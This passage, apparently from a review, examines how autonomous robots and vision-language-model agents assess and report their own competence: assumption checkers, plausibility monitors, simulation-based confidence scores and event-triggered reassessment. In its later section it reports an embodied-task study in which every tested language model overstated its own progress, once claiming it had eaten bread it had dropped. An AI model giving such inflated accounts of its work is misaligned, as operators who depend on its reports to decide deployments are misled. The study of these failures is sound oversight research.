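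False alarms could cancel out the benefit. If they also led the operator to ground a third of all agents, whether faulty or not, the results would be slightly worse than with no review. The low precision in the final experiment makes this a serious concern, although some of the reports that earned no credit repeated faults the person had already found. Before grounding an agent, an operator should have someone who knows the system check the reported fault and judge whether it matters for the mission.

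Reviewing decisions made in the new conditions, or as close to them as possible, would help. DARPA's original problem already used simulated missions, so an operator could simulate the proposed mission and review that run instead of an old one. This works only if the simulation includes whatever makes the new mission different. If a real trial is practical and the agent is model-based, the operator could also measure how often the agent's predictions match what happens next, first in familiar conditions and then in the trial. A sharp drop in that rate would be a warning that the agent's model no longer fits its surroundings, even if nobody had found the particular fault.

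## Robots that check whether their design assumptions hold

If a system's predictions stop matching what happens, the operator learns that something is wrong but not which design assumption has failed. Knowing this might let them make the assumption hold again or choose another mission. Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, point out that people who supervise autonomous systems often rely on information from the system itself. Their group at Brigham Young University in Utah developed *assumption-alignment tracking*, in which a robot's software tests its designers' assumptions during a task and uses the results to estimate the chance of success. This is a form of *self-assessment*, a system's own estimate of whether it can do a given task in given conditions.

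### From a list of assumptions to a probability

Designers begin by listing what each of the robot's decision algorithms assumes. In *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022) did this for a simulated robot that had to cross a maze to its charger before a deadline. One algorithm turned pictures from an overhead camera into a map, a second planned a path and a third drove the wheels. The mapping algorithm assumed that the robot was blue, the charger was red and nothing else had those colours. The planner assumed that only the robot moved, and the wheel controller assumed that the robot went straight when commanded to.

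The designers then write a *checker* for each assumption, a small program that uses the robot's data to test whether the assumption holds. Some checkers test an algorithm's input, such as noise in the camera image, and others test its output, for instance whether the map keeps stationary objects in the same place. In the maze study, each checker returned true or false at every time step, and the software averaged recent results to smooth out noise.

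Next, the designers run many trials, deliberately breaking some assumptions, and record the checkers' results and how long the robot took. At any moment the planner can estimate the time remaining if every assumption holds. The software corrects this estimate by finding the 15 recorded moments with the most similar checker results. In the version that Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, describe, each of these moments gives a forecast of the total time,

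*t* + *C* × *η*,

where *t* is the time already spent, *C* is the planned time remaining, and *η* is the ratio of actual to planned remaining time in the earlier trial.

Suppose the robot has been running for 60 seconds, the planner expects another 80, and the deadline is at 220 seconds. To keep the example short, suppose there are only three similar moments, with ratios of 1.1, 1.5 and 3. These ratios give forecast totals of 148, 180 and 300 seconds. If the software weights the forecasts 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 by similarity, the estimated chance of success is 0.7, the combined weight of the two forecasts that meet the deadline.

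The software looks for similar patterns of violated assumptions, not similar mazes, so experience from one place may be useful in another. Gautam and colleagues trained the model in two mazes and tested it in two others, with 41 runs in each. They varied the camera's noise and distortion and the wheels' speed and drift. In every maze, runs with more violations took longer (correlations between 0.78 and 0.89). Even before the robot moved, the estimates distinguished successes from failures better than chance.

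An operator deciding whether to deploy a robot needs such early estimates, but they depend on what the robot can sense in advance. The overhead camera showed the whole maze. Cao and colleagues also tested a simulated robot that could sense only the cells next to it, and its estimates became reliable much later in the run. Similarly, a robot in a depot cannot test the ground at its destination, so someone would have to compare the designers' list with what is known about the place.

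### What the operator would read

In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich use templates to turn the results into statements of the violated assumptions, the current chance of success, and what that chance would be if a particular assumption held. To calculate the last figure, the software switches the result from that assumption's checker and runs the model again.

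They demonstrated this with a simulated robot arranging nine blocks on a table. The robot could bring blocks into the central area, turn them over, separate them and put them in position. At two moments in one trial, the software produced these estimates:

| | Around step 6 | Around step 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Current chance of success | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Assumption considered | The robot can grip the block it has to position | The robot can reach the blocks it has to separate |
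| Chance if that assumption held | 0.75 | 0.90 |

This explanation shows an operator how to raise the probability of success more directly than most explanations do. With the earlier example's threshold of 0.8, an operator should not continue at step 6. Even if the block were made grippable, the chance of success would be only 0.75, so the operator would also have to bring the other blocks within reach.

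However, the calculation changes one checker's result and leaves the others alone, which may not be possible in practice. In the maze study, a noisy camera often made the wheels appear faulty too, so cleaning the lens could have corrected several violations at once. In the block example, the chance rose to about 0.75 once the block was grippable, as the software had estimated, but the same model produced both numbers, so the estimate may look better confirmed than it is.

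Cao and colleagues ran 66 trials, using 47 to train the model and 19 to test it. They report an *area under the ROC curve* of 0.916. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. They also report a *probability calibration* error of 8.6%, meaning that stated probabilities differed from observed success rates by an average of about nine percentage points. An error of that size could put a stated probability of 0.75 on the wrong side of the threshold.

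Only seven of the test trials were failures, so a few unusual ones could have changed the scores a lot. The researchers also randomly split the trials into training and test sets, so the test trials were no more unusual than the training trials. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform in new conditions.

Cao and colleagues did not run a user study either. They judged the statements themselves, and they acknowledge that they already knew what labels such as "hasPossession" meant. Their published example also appears to contain a mistake, because at the later moment it still lists the gripping assumption as violated, while the text says the assumption now holds. Such an error could lead an operator to try to free a block that is no longer stuck.

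### Why the best plan can still fail

A planner can often justify its plan by showing that no alternative scores better, for example on cost. Cao and colleagues point out that the planner may still be unsuited to its surroundings. The plan is the best one in the planner's model of the world, and that model may be wrong.

In one of the 2023 experiments, a simulated robot calculated the best move for every cell of a maze, and after 15 moves the researchers added walls. From about move 29 the robot repeatedly hit walls. But its plan was still the best for the original maze, so a justification of the plan would have been just as convincing as before the walls were added.

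One checker detected at move 16 that the neighbouring cells did not match the assumed maze. The estimated chance of success fell, then recovered two moves later because the robot was still getting closer to its goal. No assumption checker covered collisions, so an estimate based only on assumption checkers did not respond to the collisions until move 36. Cao and colleagues had also written *progress checkers*, which measured the robot's speed, the distance it had covered and how often it had hit a wall. An estimate that combined both kinds of checker responded to the new walls and to the collisions.

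### When the change is outside the training data

The researchers made other sudden changes to the simulated maze robot and to a real robot arm, a Sawyer, which also arranged blocks:

| Change during the task | Result from the assumption checkers | Estimate from those checkers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Camera noise within the range used in training | Violations detected at once | Fell at once |
| Wheel drift much worse than in training | Violations detected | Stayed high for a long time |
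| A person moved each block as the real arm reached for it | Movement missed, because a checker did not work properly | Wrongly predicted success |

The wheel damage is the most relevant case for an operator working outside the design conditions. The robot drove in circles and its checkers detected a problem, but the model had not been trained on such severe drift and kept predicting success. A likely reason is that the checkers returned only true or false, so severe drift could look much like the mild drift the robot had handled in training. An operator should therefore give more weight to the list of violated assumptions than to the probability when conditions are new. Displaying the amount of drift beside the largest amount in the training trials would also help.

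With the moving blocks, the progress checkers made up for the faulty checker. An estimate that included them predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds, because the arm kept failing to pick anything up. After a minute the person stopped interfering, and the arm finished on time.

The probabilities for the real arm were also poorly calibrated. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) reports a calibration error of 24.4%. That is about the difference between the 95% and 70% success rates in the earlier deployment example, so an operator who trusted these probabilities could easily make the wrong decision.

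They trained another model to estimate whether the original prediction was correct. One of its inputs was how far the current checker results were from those in the training data. Its calibration error was 2.6%. Its ranking score was 0.948, compared with 0.774 for the original, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the new model separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, while the original separates successes from failures. A standard statistical correction reduced the original model's calibration error to 1.8% but left its ranking score unchanged.

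All the data for the real arm came from normal runs and runs with camera faults. The results show that extra data can correct the probabilities for familiar problems, but they don't show that either method would work for a new problem, such as a damaged gripper.

### Assumptions that nobody listed

The main objection to the method is that designers cannot list every assumption. Cao and colleagues accept that a complete list may be infeasible, particularly for a robot built from other people's software. They suggest that the makers of common robot software could publish its assumptions or supply checkers with it. This would also help operators who have no access to the designers.

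Even a listed assumption may go unchecked. Gautam and colleagues knew that the maze robot's software assumed a particular camera position, but they did not write a checker for this assumption because doing so was too difficult. Yet one of the templates in the later block study reads "All my assumptions are satisfied." If a robot without such a checker displayed that message after someone moved its camera, the operator would have no reason to suspect a problem. The message should at least name the assumptions the software cannot check.

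A checker also needs a limit, which the designers may not know, as with the ground texture that Ingenuity's navigation needed.

Learned policies make the problem harder because many of their assumptions come from training data and nobody wrote them down. Tests that vary one condition at a time, like those in *LIBERO-Plus*, can reveal some of these assumptions. Designers could then add checkers, but only for the conditions someone thought to vary.

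Checkers also take work to write. The maze robot needed about 1,100 lines of code to do its task and more than 2,700 to assess itself. Gautam and colleagues found that the sensor checkers alone predicted success well, so designers may not need every checker. But a smaller set that predicts well can still be inadequate for explanation, because the robot cannot report the violation of an assumption it does not check.

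Progress checkers partly answer the objection because they can detect trouble whatever its cause. But they respond only after the robot has started to perform badly, and they don't identify what is wrong. They are more useful for stopping a supervised mission than for deciding whether to start one.

### Checking whether outputs are plausible

Another approach is to check a system's outputs against general knowledge, which does not require a list of the system's assumptions. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) does this with "reasonableness monitors". Given the description "a mailbox crossing the street", the monitor identifies the action as a kind of movement and looks up mailboxes in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. It finds that a mailbox cannot move by itself, so it rejects the description and gives this as the reason. If the description adds "in a hurricane",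 the monitor accepts it, because wind can move a mailbox.

Gilpin tested the monitor on 100 descriptions, half of them reasonable. It misclassified 18, mostly because of faulty links in ConceptNet. For example, ConceptNet linked hamburgers to food and food to animals, so the monitor classified a hamburger crossing the street as reasonable, with the explanation that a hamburger is an animal. In Gilpin and Kagal (2019), *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, 100 people rated how convincing a set of the monitor's explanations were, and the average was 3.94 out of 5. These ratings do not show that the explanations helped anyone make a better decision.

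Gilpin also applied the idea to a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. In a simulation of the crash, one monitor flagged these labels as inconsistent, while another accepted the laser sensor's detection of a large moving object. A program that compared their explanations recommended slowing down and steering away. Nobody had needed to list the assumption that the software would classify a pedestrian consistently. But Gilpin designed the simulation after the crash and supplied the changing labels, so it does not show that the monitors would catch an unfamiliar failure.

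A larger test used real driving data in which Gilpin had altered the label or size of about half the objects. The system judged 93.5% of objects correctly, wrongly flagged 4.8% and missed errors in 1.7%. About half the objects were unaltered, so it wrongly flagged nearly one in ten of the unaltered ones. At these rates, if only one object in 100 had an error in ordinary driving, the system would catch about 97 of the 100 errors among 10,000 objects but also raise about 950 false alarms. Only 9% of its alarms would be genuine, so an operator would soon learn to ignore them.

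Plausibility rules also contain assumptions. HAKUTO-R's plausibility filter rejected correct altitude readings. Such a check can also accept a wrong output that looks ordinary. A monitor that compares independent sources, as in the Uber simulation, is more likely to catch that error, but it still needs a rule for deciding which source to trust.

### Comparing expected and observed behaviour

*Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) starts from a mismatch between what a system does and what its controller expects. In the main example, a wind park's control system orders a turbine to operate normally, but the turbine adjusts its blades instead.

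The method uses a simple model of the turbine from the controller's point of view, a more detailed model of how the turbine works, and a list of conditions, such as high wind and sufficient battery power. A program checks whether the two models can reach the same final state under all these conditions. If they cannot, it removes conflicting conditions from the turbine's list until they can, and the removed conditions are the explanation. Here, removing high wind resolves the conflict, so the turbine reports that the wind is too strong. In another example, a traffic controller orders a car to proceed but the car stops, and the program identifies a pedestrian as the reason.

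This kind of comparison can detect a problem without a list of possible causes, because the designers need to specify only what the system should do. However, the program can explain the problem only by choosing from conditions that someone has already written down. If ice stopped a turbine and the model did not include ice, the controller could still detect that the turbine had not followed its command, but the program could not give the right reason.

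Alkhiyami and colleagues tested the method only on models. The calculation took 0.22 seconds for a turbine model with 10 states and about 72 seconds for one with 31. A planner preparing a mission could wait 72 seconds, but that is too long for a crew with a minute to act. The researchers propose storing explanations for expected problems in advance so that the method can be used in real time. An operator facing an unexpected problem would still have to wait for the full calculation, and the model might not include the cause.

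## Robots that report their chance of success

A robot can also estimate its chance of success by simulating a mission many times and recording how each run ends. Its designers then don't have to write a checker for every assumption, but the estimate depends on the simulator.

DARPA supported this kind of research through its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, which has since ended. When it announced the programme, DARPA (2019) wrote that autonomous systems could not tell people in real time when a change in weather or lighting was affecting their performance. Jiangying Zhou of DARPA, quoted by OODA Loop, wanted machines to indicate which conditions they handle well and which they have little experience of. DARPA's *CAML* lists among the programme's aims helping operators choose machines for a mission and decide how much autonomy to give them.

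DARPA also asked the research teams how they would check such reports. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria: whether a report covers everything that affects performance, whether it gets each effect right, whether its predictions are accurate, and whether the system then performs at the stated level. The first is probably the hardest to meet outside the design conditions, because people may not know which new influences to include.

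### Five factors

In Israelsen and colleagues' method, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence*, "self-confidence" is a rating of how well a system is likely to do. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) explain in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that an earlier approach required experts to assign these ratings by hand for each scenario. Experts can't do that for a mission nobody foresaw, so the newer method calculates the ratings from the software's own planning.

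Their running example is a driverless truck that must deliver doughnuts before a motorcycle gang catches it. Sensors along the roads give some information about where the gang is. A dispatcher cannot steer the truck but can approve or cancel each trip, which makes the dispatcher an operator deciding whether to deploy. Five factors affect how confident the dispatcher should be:

| Factor | Question about the truck |
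|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Has the software correctly translated the dispatcher's wishes into goals? |
| Model and data validity | Do the roads, the truck and the gang behave as the software's model predicts? |
| Solver quality | Is the planning method good enough for this road network? |
| Expected outcome | If the truck follows its plan, how well is the trip likely to go? |
| Past experience | How did similar trips go, including those of other trucks? |

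Israelsen and colleagues worked out how to calculate solver quality and expected outcome. Both calculations assume that the software's model of the world is valid, which makes these scores easier to calculate than the other three. The scores are therefore reliable only if the model is valid, and a reliable expected outcome also requires a good plan. HAKUTO-R's operators most needed a warning about their model, because their simulations did not adequately cover the terrain.

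The solver quality score compares the truck's planner with a slower, more thorough one. A planner on a vehicle has limited time and computing power, so it examines only some of the possible plans. Running the thorough planner before every trip would be impractical, so the researchers trained neural networks on 341 random road maps to predict how well the thorough planner would do. A score of 1 means the two planners are about equally good, while a score near 0 means the truck's planner is much worse.

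In one set of simulations, planners that looked six to ten moves ahead did about equally well on a map with 13 junctions. On a map with 45 junctions, planners that looked seven or ten moves ahead did much worse than one that looked 25 moves ahead. A dispatcher who moved a truck from a small town to a city could therefore get a low solver score even though the truck had not changed.

This score also helps explain a poor expected outcome. In another simulation, the outcome score fell to its minimum because the planner had not finished its calculations. A finished plan did well on the same map. A dispatcher who saw only the outcome score might have cancelled the trip instead of giving the planner more time.

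### Calculating the outcome score

The software simulates the mission many times and adds up the reward in each run. Someone must also choose a threshold, the lowest acceptable reward. Let *U* be the average amount by which the runs exceed the threshold, counting any run below it as zero. Let *L* be the average shortfall, counting any run above it as zero. The ratio *U*/*L* compares gains with shortfalls, but it can take any value from zero to infinity. Israelsen and colleagues convert it to a scale from −1 to +1. With their setting for the steepness of the scale at 1, the formula is

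score = 2 / (1 + *L*/*U*) − 1 = (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*).

Suppose a robot earns 100 points for reaching its goal, loses 100 for falling into a crater and loses 1 for every move. In 80 of 100 simulated runs it reaches the goal after 20 moves and earns 80 points. In the other 20 it falls into a crater after 10 moves and ends with −110. With a threshold of 0,

*U* = 0.80 × 80 = 64

*L* = 0.20 × 110 = 22

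score = (64 − 22) / (64 + 22) ≈ +0.49.

The robot succeeds in 80% of the runs, so the score is not a 49% chance of success. The score is positive whenever the average reward is above the threshold, which here requires a success rate above 110/190, or about 58%. This is the deployment rule with *B* = 80 and *C* = 110. In the earlier example, where a success was worth 1 and a failure −4, the 95% system would score +0.65 and the 70% system −0.26, so the sign of the score would give the right decision in both cases.

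The score mixes the chance of success with the stakes, which is a drawback for an operator. A mission that gains 1 point in 99 runs out of 100 and loses 34 in the other also scores +0.49. An operator with only one robot may care a great deal whether the chance of losing it is 20% or 1%. The score also uses the rewards the designers chose, so an operator who minds a loss more than they did would have to recalculate it.

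Reporting the success rate as well would solve both problems. Israelsen and colleagues describe a variant that uses only how often runs fall above or below the threshold and ignores the size of gains and losses. If *p* is the share of successful runs, this score is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so an operator can recover *p* and apply their own values for *B* and *C*.

### When the simulator is wrong

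Now suppose that new craters have appeared, and the robot would really reach its goal in only 40 runs out of 100. If the rewards for success and failure stay the same, *U* is 32, *L* is 66 and the correct score is

(32 − 66) / (32 + 66) ≈ −0.35.

The average mission would lose 34 points instead of gaining 42. But the robot calculates its score from the simulator, so it still reports +0.49 if the simulator does not include the new craters. Running 10,000 simulations instead of 100 would make the figure more precise but not more accurate.

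Testing the robot's predictions beforehand may not reveal the problem either. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. In the original conditions, a robot that always predicts 0.8 gets

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16.

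After the craters appear, the same prediction scores 0.40, while a correct prediction of 0.4 would score 0.24. The operator could discover this only by sending robots on missions in the new conditions and recording the results, and would lose some robots doing so.

Engineers often build a simulator from the same assumptions as the design, so it can easily share the design's errors. They can simulate a violated assumption if they know about it, as Ingenuity's team did before flying over uneven ground on Flight 9. An operator who suspects a change but doesn't know its size could ask for scores from several versions of the simulator, such as ones with more craters or less grip. In the crater example, the decision changes only if the success rate falls below 58%, so the operator would want to know how bad the ground must be for that to happen.

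A robot can also estimate its chance of success from a record of its past attempts. In *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020), a robot stores a success probability for each action and updates it after every attempt. For a new task made up of known steps, it multiplies their probabilities. Seven steps that each succeed 98% of the time would give about 87%. However, the robot assumes a 50% chance of success for a basic action it has never tried, so seven untried steps would give less than 1%, even if all of them were easy.

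Such a record does not depend on a simulator, but it reflects the conditions in which the robot collected it. Frasca and colleagues store one probability for each action and its target, so a robot that had learned to walk on a laboratory floor would start with the same probability on gravel. The estimate would improve with experience on gravel, but not in time for the first mission.

### Whether the reports improve decisions

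Brett Israelsen tested the doughnut truck's reports on 255 people recruited online. Each person saw maps of 40 possible trips and decided whether to send the truck on each one. They earned money for successful deliveries and paid a large penalty if the gang caught the truck or a small one if they cancelled the trip. Some participants were given the outcome score, the solver score or both, expressed in words, and others were given neither.

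Israelsen and Ahmed report that the scores strongly improved people's results, and Israelsen and colleagues report that people who received both scores did significantly better than the other groups. The scores had a weaker effect on stated trust and almost no effect on how long people took to decide. Of the experiments described so far, this one is closest to the operator's decision, because participants had to choose between sending a system and keeping it at home. But Israelsen and Ahmed write that they assumed the model described the task perfectly when they studied both scores. The study therefore shows that people can use a good report, but it did not test what they would do with a report from a faulty simulator.

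Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gave 155 people more control. Participants guided a simulated robot across a grid with craters, which ended the mission, and debris, which could push the robot off course. They could let it drive itself, take over or abort. Before some groups of missions, the robot reported its confidence in words based on 100 simulated runs. A score of +0.49 would count as "good" and −0.35 as "bad". (The formula printed in the paper cannot produce a negative score with the study's threshold of zero. The robots did report "bad" confidence, so the software presumably used the standard formula.)

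The researchers gave some participants *informed* reports based on the simulations and others random reports. Everyone also completed missions without reports. Participants had significantly fewer failures with informed reports than with none, and they aborted more often. Each mission started with 5 bonus points. Participants lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort and 0.1 for each move they drove manually. Leaving manual driving aside, aborting saves 2 points if the robot would have failed and loses 3 if it would have succeeded. Aborting more missions therefore raises the total score only if over 60% of those missions would have failed.

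The scoring also shows why the threshold matters. In the crater example, a robot with a 45% chance of success would score just below −0.25 and report "bad" confidence, but a participant would earn 2.25 points on average by letting it drive and only 2 by aborting. The report would be correct by the robot's own standard but could still lead the participant to abort when letting it drive was the better choice.

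Informed reports did not significantly raise people's stated trust in the robot's capability or reliability, although Conlon and colleagues mention "small increases" in their summary. Stated trust rose much more when the robot drove better. The researchers suggest participants may have rated only the robot's driving and ignored the quality of its reports. The reports did affect how people used the robot, since people drove more of the route themselves when its stated confidence was low. A questionnaire alone would therefore have been a poor measure of how much people relied on the robot.

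People tended to follow even random reports. This is worrying outside the design conditions, because a report from an outdated simulator looks the same as a good one. Participants also had little information to check the reports against, since they could see only obstacles close to the robot and areas it had already explored, while the simulations used the whole layout. That may be why the informed reports were so useful, but a robot sent somewhere new would often lack a complete map too.

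The study may even have included some reports from a faulty simulator. Half of the experimental conditions used a robot that chose its moves at random half the time. Conlon and colleagues describe calculating the reports from the normal driving policy and mention no separate calculation for this robot. If they made none, the informed reports for this robot were based on a better driver than the one participants had.

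### Reassessing during a mission

A report made before departure can become outdated if conditions change. Rerunning the simulations constantly would keep it current but could take too much computing power. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) introduces *event-triggered reassessment*, in which the robot reruns the simulations only when its observations stop matching its predictions.

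The initial simulations predict what the robot should observe at each moment of the mission. During the mission, the software calculates a *surprise index*, the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one. If the index falls below 0.05, a limit the researchers chose, the robot repeats the simulations from its current position and issues a new report. Suppose the predicted distance travelled by a certain time is normally distributed, with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the robot has travelled 9.5 metres, the index is about 0.32, well above the limit. If it has travelled only 9 metres, the index is about 0.046, so the robot runs the simulations again.

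When the software tracks several quantities, it uses the lowest index. Even with a perfect model, the index for each quantity would fall below 0.05 by chance in about one check out of 20. This is less harmful than an ordinary false alarm, because the new simulations should produce much the same report as before. The main drawback is the time the simulations take.

In the 2023 experiments, a simulated robot had to deliver supplies to one of three places while avoiding craters and zones of dust, which made its movements less predictable. The software tracked the number of craters and dust zones in view, so it could react before the robot reached them. The robot chose the destination with the best score. Conlon and colleagues compared this method with a single assessment at the start and with a random choice, using 100 attempts for each.

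When the obstacles stayed in place, both kinds of assessment led to more deliveries than a random choice, and reassessment had no advantage over a single assessment. When the obstacles moved shortly after departure, reassessment did significantly better than both alternatives. In a second experiment, the robot's confidence fell when the researchers added obstacles along the way and rose when they removed them. Increases in confidence are also useful, because an operator can use them to recognize when a robot needs less supervision than planned.

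Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, then tried the method on a real wheeled robot. They used the surprise index as a measure of model quality, which fills part of the gap left by the original five factors. They ran the robot 20 times in each of three conditions, and did the same in simulation. The table gives the average index, where 1 means close agreement between predictions and observations:

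| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground included in the robot's model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected obstacle blocking the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the real robot's index fell much less on unexpected rough ground than the simulated robot's. A limit that works well in simulation may therefore be too low for the real machine. Raising the limit makes the reports more accurate but triggers more simulations. In the simulated tests, checking the index took about 0.003 seconds. A full reassessment took about 46 seconds, which is too slow for a crew with only a minute to act.

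The researchers also ran ten demonstrations with a supervisor. Each time, they placed a cardboard box in front of the robot, which stopped, repeated its simulations and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box and returned control, and the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. The supervisor was Nicholas Conlon, the paper's first author, although Israelsen and colleagues cite this work among studies with human participants. Conlon knew what the reports meant and how the robot worked, so the demonstrations show that the equipment works but not that it would help an ordinary operator.

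### What reassessment would miss

In the 2023 experiments, the simulator used the same rules to move the robot as the test environment. It lacked only the new obstacles, which the robot could detect within ten squares and add to its map. The cardboard box in the demonstrations carried tags that the robot's camera could recognise. In both cases, the robot could correct its simulator as soon as it detected the change.

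Damaged wheels would be harder to handle. The robot would fall behind its predicted position, the surprise index would drop and the software would repeat the simulations. But if the simulator still modeled undamaged wheels, the new report would allow for the time already lost and then predict normal progress for the rest of the route. This could happen several times, with the robot reporting a high chance of success each time. The operator should therefore see the surprise index as well as the new score, as the supervisor did in the 2024 demonstrations. If the index keeps falling soon after each reassessment, the simulator is probably wrong, and the operator should stop relying on its score.

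The software also has to assume that the observations are right. When HAKUTO-R's measured altitude jumped, its filter assumed that the measurement was wrong. Event-triggered reassessment would have rechecked the prediction instead, but with a broken sensor it would start the new simulations from a false position. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework largely assumes that perception is accurate.

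Some changes would not trigger a reassessment. Designers choose which quantities to track, and a robot that tracks only its position would not react to an overheating battery until the robot slowed down. A change can also go unnoticed when the model is very uncertain, because it predicts such a wide range of positions that almost nothing is surprising. And some failures happen without warning, such as falling into a crater that the robot could not see.

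Many robots also lack a suitable simulator. Israelsen and colleagues note that the outcome score is much harder to calculate for a model-free policy, like the one Oregon State's tank agent uses. Some robots run by large models can state their confidence in words without simulating the mission.

Before its first mission in a new place, a robot has no observations from there to compare with the predictions. If a short trial there is safe, a low surprise index would be a good reason to call the robot back. A high index would support the simulator's predictions only for the ground the robot had covered.

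## Robots run by large models that judge their own progress

Some newer robots run on a *vision-language model*, a neural network trained on huge numbers of pictures and texts. The robot's software sends the model a camera picture, an instruction and a list of possible actions, and the model outputs the next action in words. A *vision-language-action model*, like those researchers tested on LIBERO, outputs arm movements instead. Neither kind has a list of assumptions that a checker could test, or an explicit simulator that could estimate the chance of success in advance.

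An operator can ask a robot's vision-language model in ordinary language how far the robot has got with its task and how likely it is to finish. The model will answer even in a place it was not prepared for. But the same network also chose the robot's actions, so one misreading of the scene can make both the answer and the actions wrong.

### Asking the model during the task

In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how far an operator could rely on a model's answers about its own progress. They gave eight models 100 tasks in simulated indoor scenes, from waving a hand to sequences such as washing one's face and then eating bread. In each round, a model received one first-person picture, text describing the visible objects, and a history of its actions, then chose one of 42 actions or stopped. In about half of the runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for instance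 by making the model's simulated body drop an object or stop halfway through a movement. The simulator gave no error message, so the model had to detect the problem from its next observation.

Before starting, the model forecast which of the task's requirements it would meet. In each round it reported which ones it had met so far and whether its last action had brought progress, no change or a setback, and it updated its forecast. At the end it reviewed the whole task. It attached a confidence to every report, and the researchers' software checked the reports against the simulator's records, counting a list of requirements as correct only if it matched exactly. The confidence was therefore the model's estimate of the chance that its report was right, which could differ from the chance that the mission would succeed. For example, a model could forecast failure with 90% confidence. But the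 models usually began by forecasting almost complete success, so the two chances were nearly the same for most forecasts.

All eight models overestimated their progress, by 10.6 to 22 percentage points late in the task. Yang and colleagues suggest that early reports are easier because the right answer is often that nothing is finished yet. Later, the model has to check which requirements it has met and whether they still hold. The models' forecasts of the final result became more accurate as the task went on, but the models generally still overestimated what they had completed after it ended.

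Some mistakes were basic. One model that had to eat bread ate an aubergine, then reported with 96% confidence that this was progress. In another run, the simulator made the model drop its bread. The model took its empty hand as a sign that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor and its hunger reading had not changed.

Such mistakes also distorted the forecasts. When a model wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast in the same round, the completion it expected rose by an average of 30.6 points, while its forecast accuracy fell by 27.3 points. An operator in another room would have seen more optimistic but less accurate forecasts.

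### Good ranking with bad probabilities

An operator deciding whether to start a mission has only the first forecast. The table gives each model's ranking score and its calibration error before and after a statistical correction. The ranking score here measures how well the model's confidence separated correct forecasts from wrong ones, and guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Ranking score | Calibration error | Error after correction |
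|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.2% | 35.3% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.6% | 55.2% | 13.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79.7% | 33.6% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 77.2% | 34.5% | 8.5% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 76.8% | 40.1% | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.8% | 26.1% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 73.6% | 14.4% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.5% | 49.2% | 7.3% |

DeepSeek's model had the worst probabilities but the second-best ranking, while Terra had the best probabilities and the second-worst ranking. This can happen because a robot can be overconfident overall and still tend to give higher confidence to the missions that succeed. Suppose it states a confidence of 0.97 for 50 missions and 0.87 for another 50, and succeeds in 45 of the first group and 25 of the second. Its average confidence is 0.92 but it succeeds only 70% of the time, so it is badly overconfident, yet its ranking score is about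 74%.

With the payoffs and the threshold of 0.8 from the earlier deployment example, an operator who believed these numbers would send the robot on all 100 missions and lose an average of 0.50 per mission. If a correction changed 0.97 to 0.90 and 0.87 to 0.50, the operator would send the robot on only the first 50 missions and gain an average of 0.25 over all 100.

Yang and colleagues used a correction of this kind. It replaces a stated confidence *q* with

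σ(*a* × logit(*q*) + *b*),

where logit(*q*) is the logarithm of the odds *q*/(1 − *q*), and σ converts the result back into a probability. The researchers chose *a* and *b* separately for each model and type of report, to fit past results. In the example, *a* = 1.4 and *b* = −2.65 would work. Because *a* cannot be negative, the correction never reverses the order of two reports, so it cannot improve a poor ranking.

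Gemini's reports on whether its last action had made progress show the danger of looking only at calibration. After correction, their calibration error was 0.03%, the lowest in the study, but their ranking score was only 53%. The correction had put all the reports into the same narrow band of confidence, which matched Gemini's average accuracy but gave an operator almost no help in deciding which reports to doubt.

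The researchers did not test the correction under changed conditions. They fitted it on four-fifths of the tasks and tested it on the rest, but all the tasks came from the same simulator and had the same kinds of interference. Suppose the robot in the example moves to a new building, where its success rates fall to 60% and 20% but its stated confidence stays the same. The correction would still turn 0.97 into 0.90, and the operator would lose an average of 1.00 per mission that looked safe. The ranking would still be right, but the operator could use it only to compare missions, not to judge whether any of them is good enough.

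The ranking may not carry over either. The 100 tasks varied widely in difficulty, and a model could score well by being less confident about long tasks than about short ones such as waving a hand. An operator choosing between similar missions might get less help from the ranking. Yang and colleagues sensibly recommend using corrected confidence as a relative signal of when to check the robot's work or call a person, but it is much weaker evidence for deciding to send a robot somewhere new.

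### Rewarding a robot for acting alone

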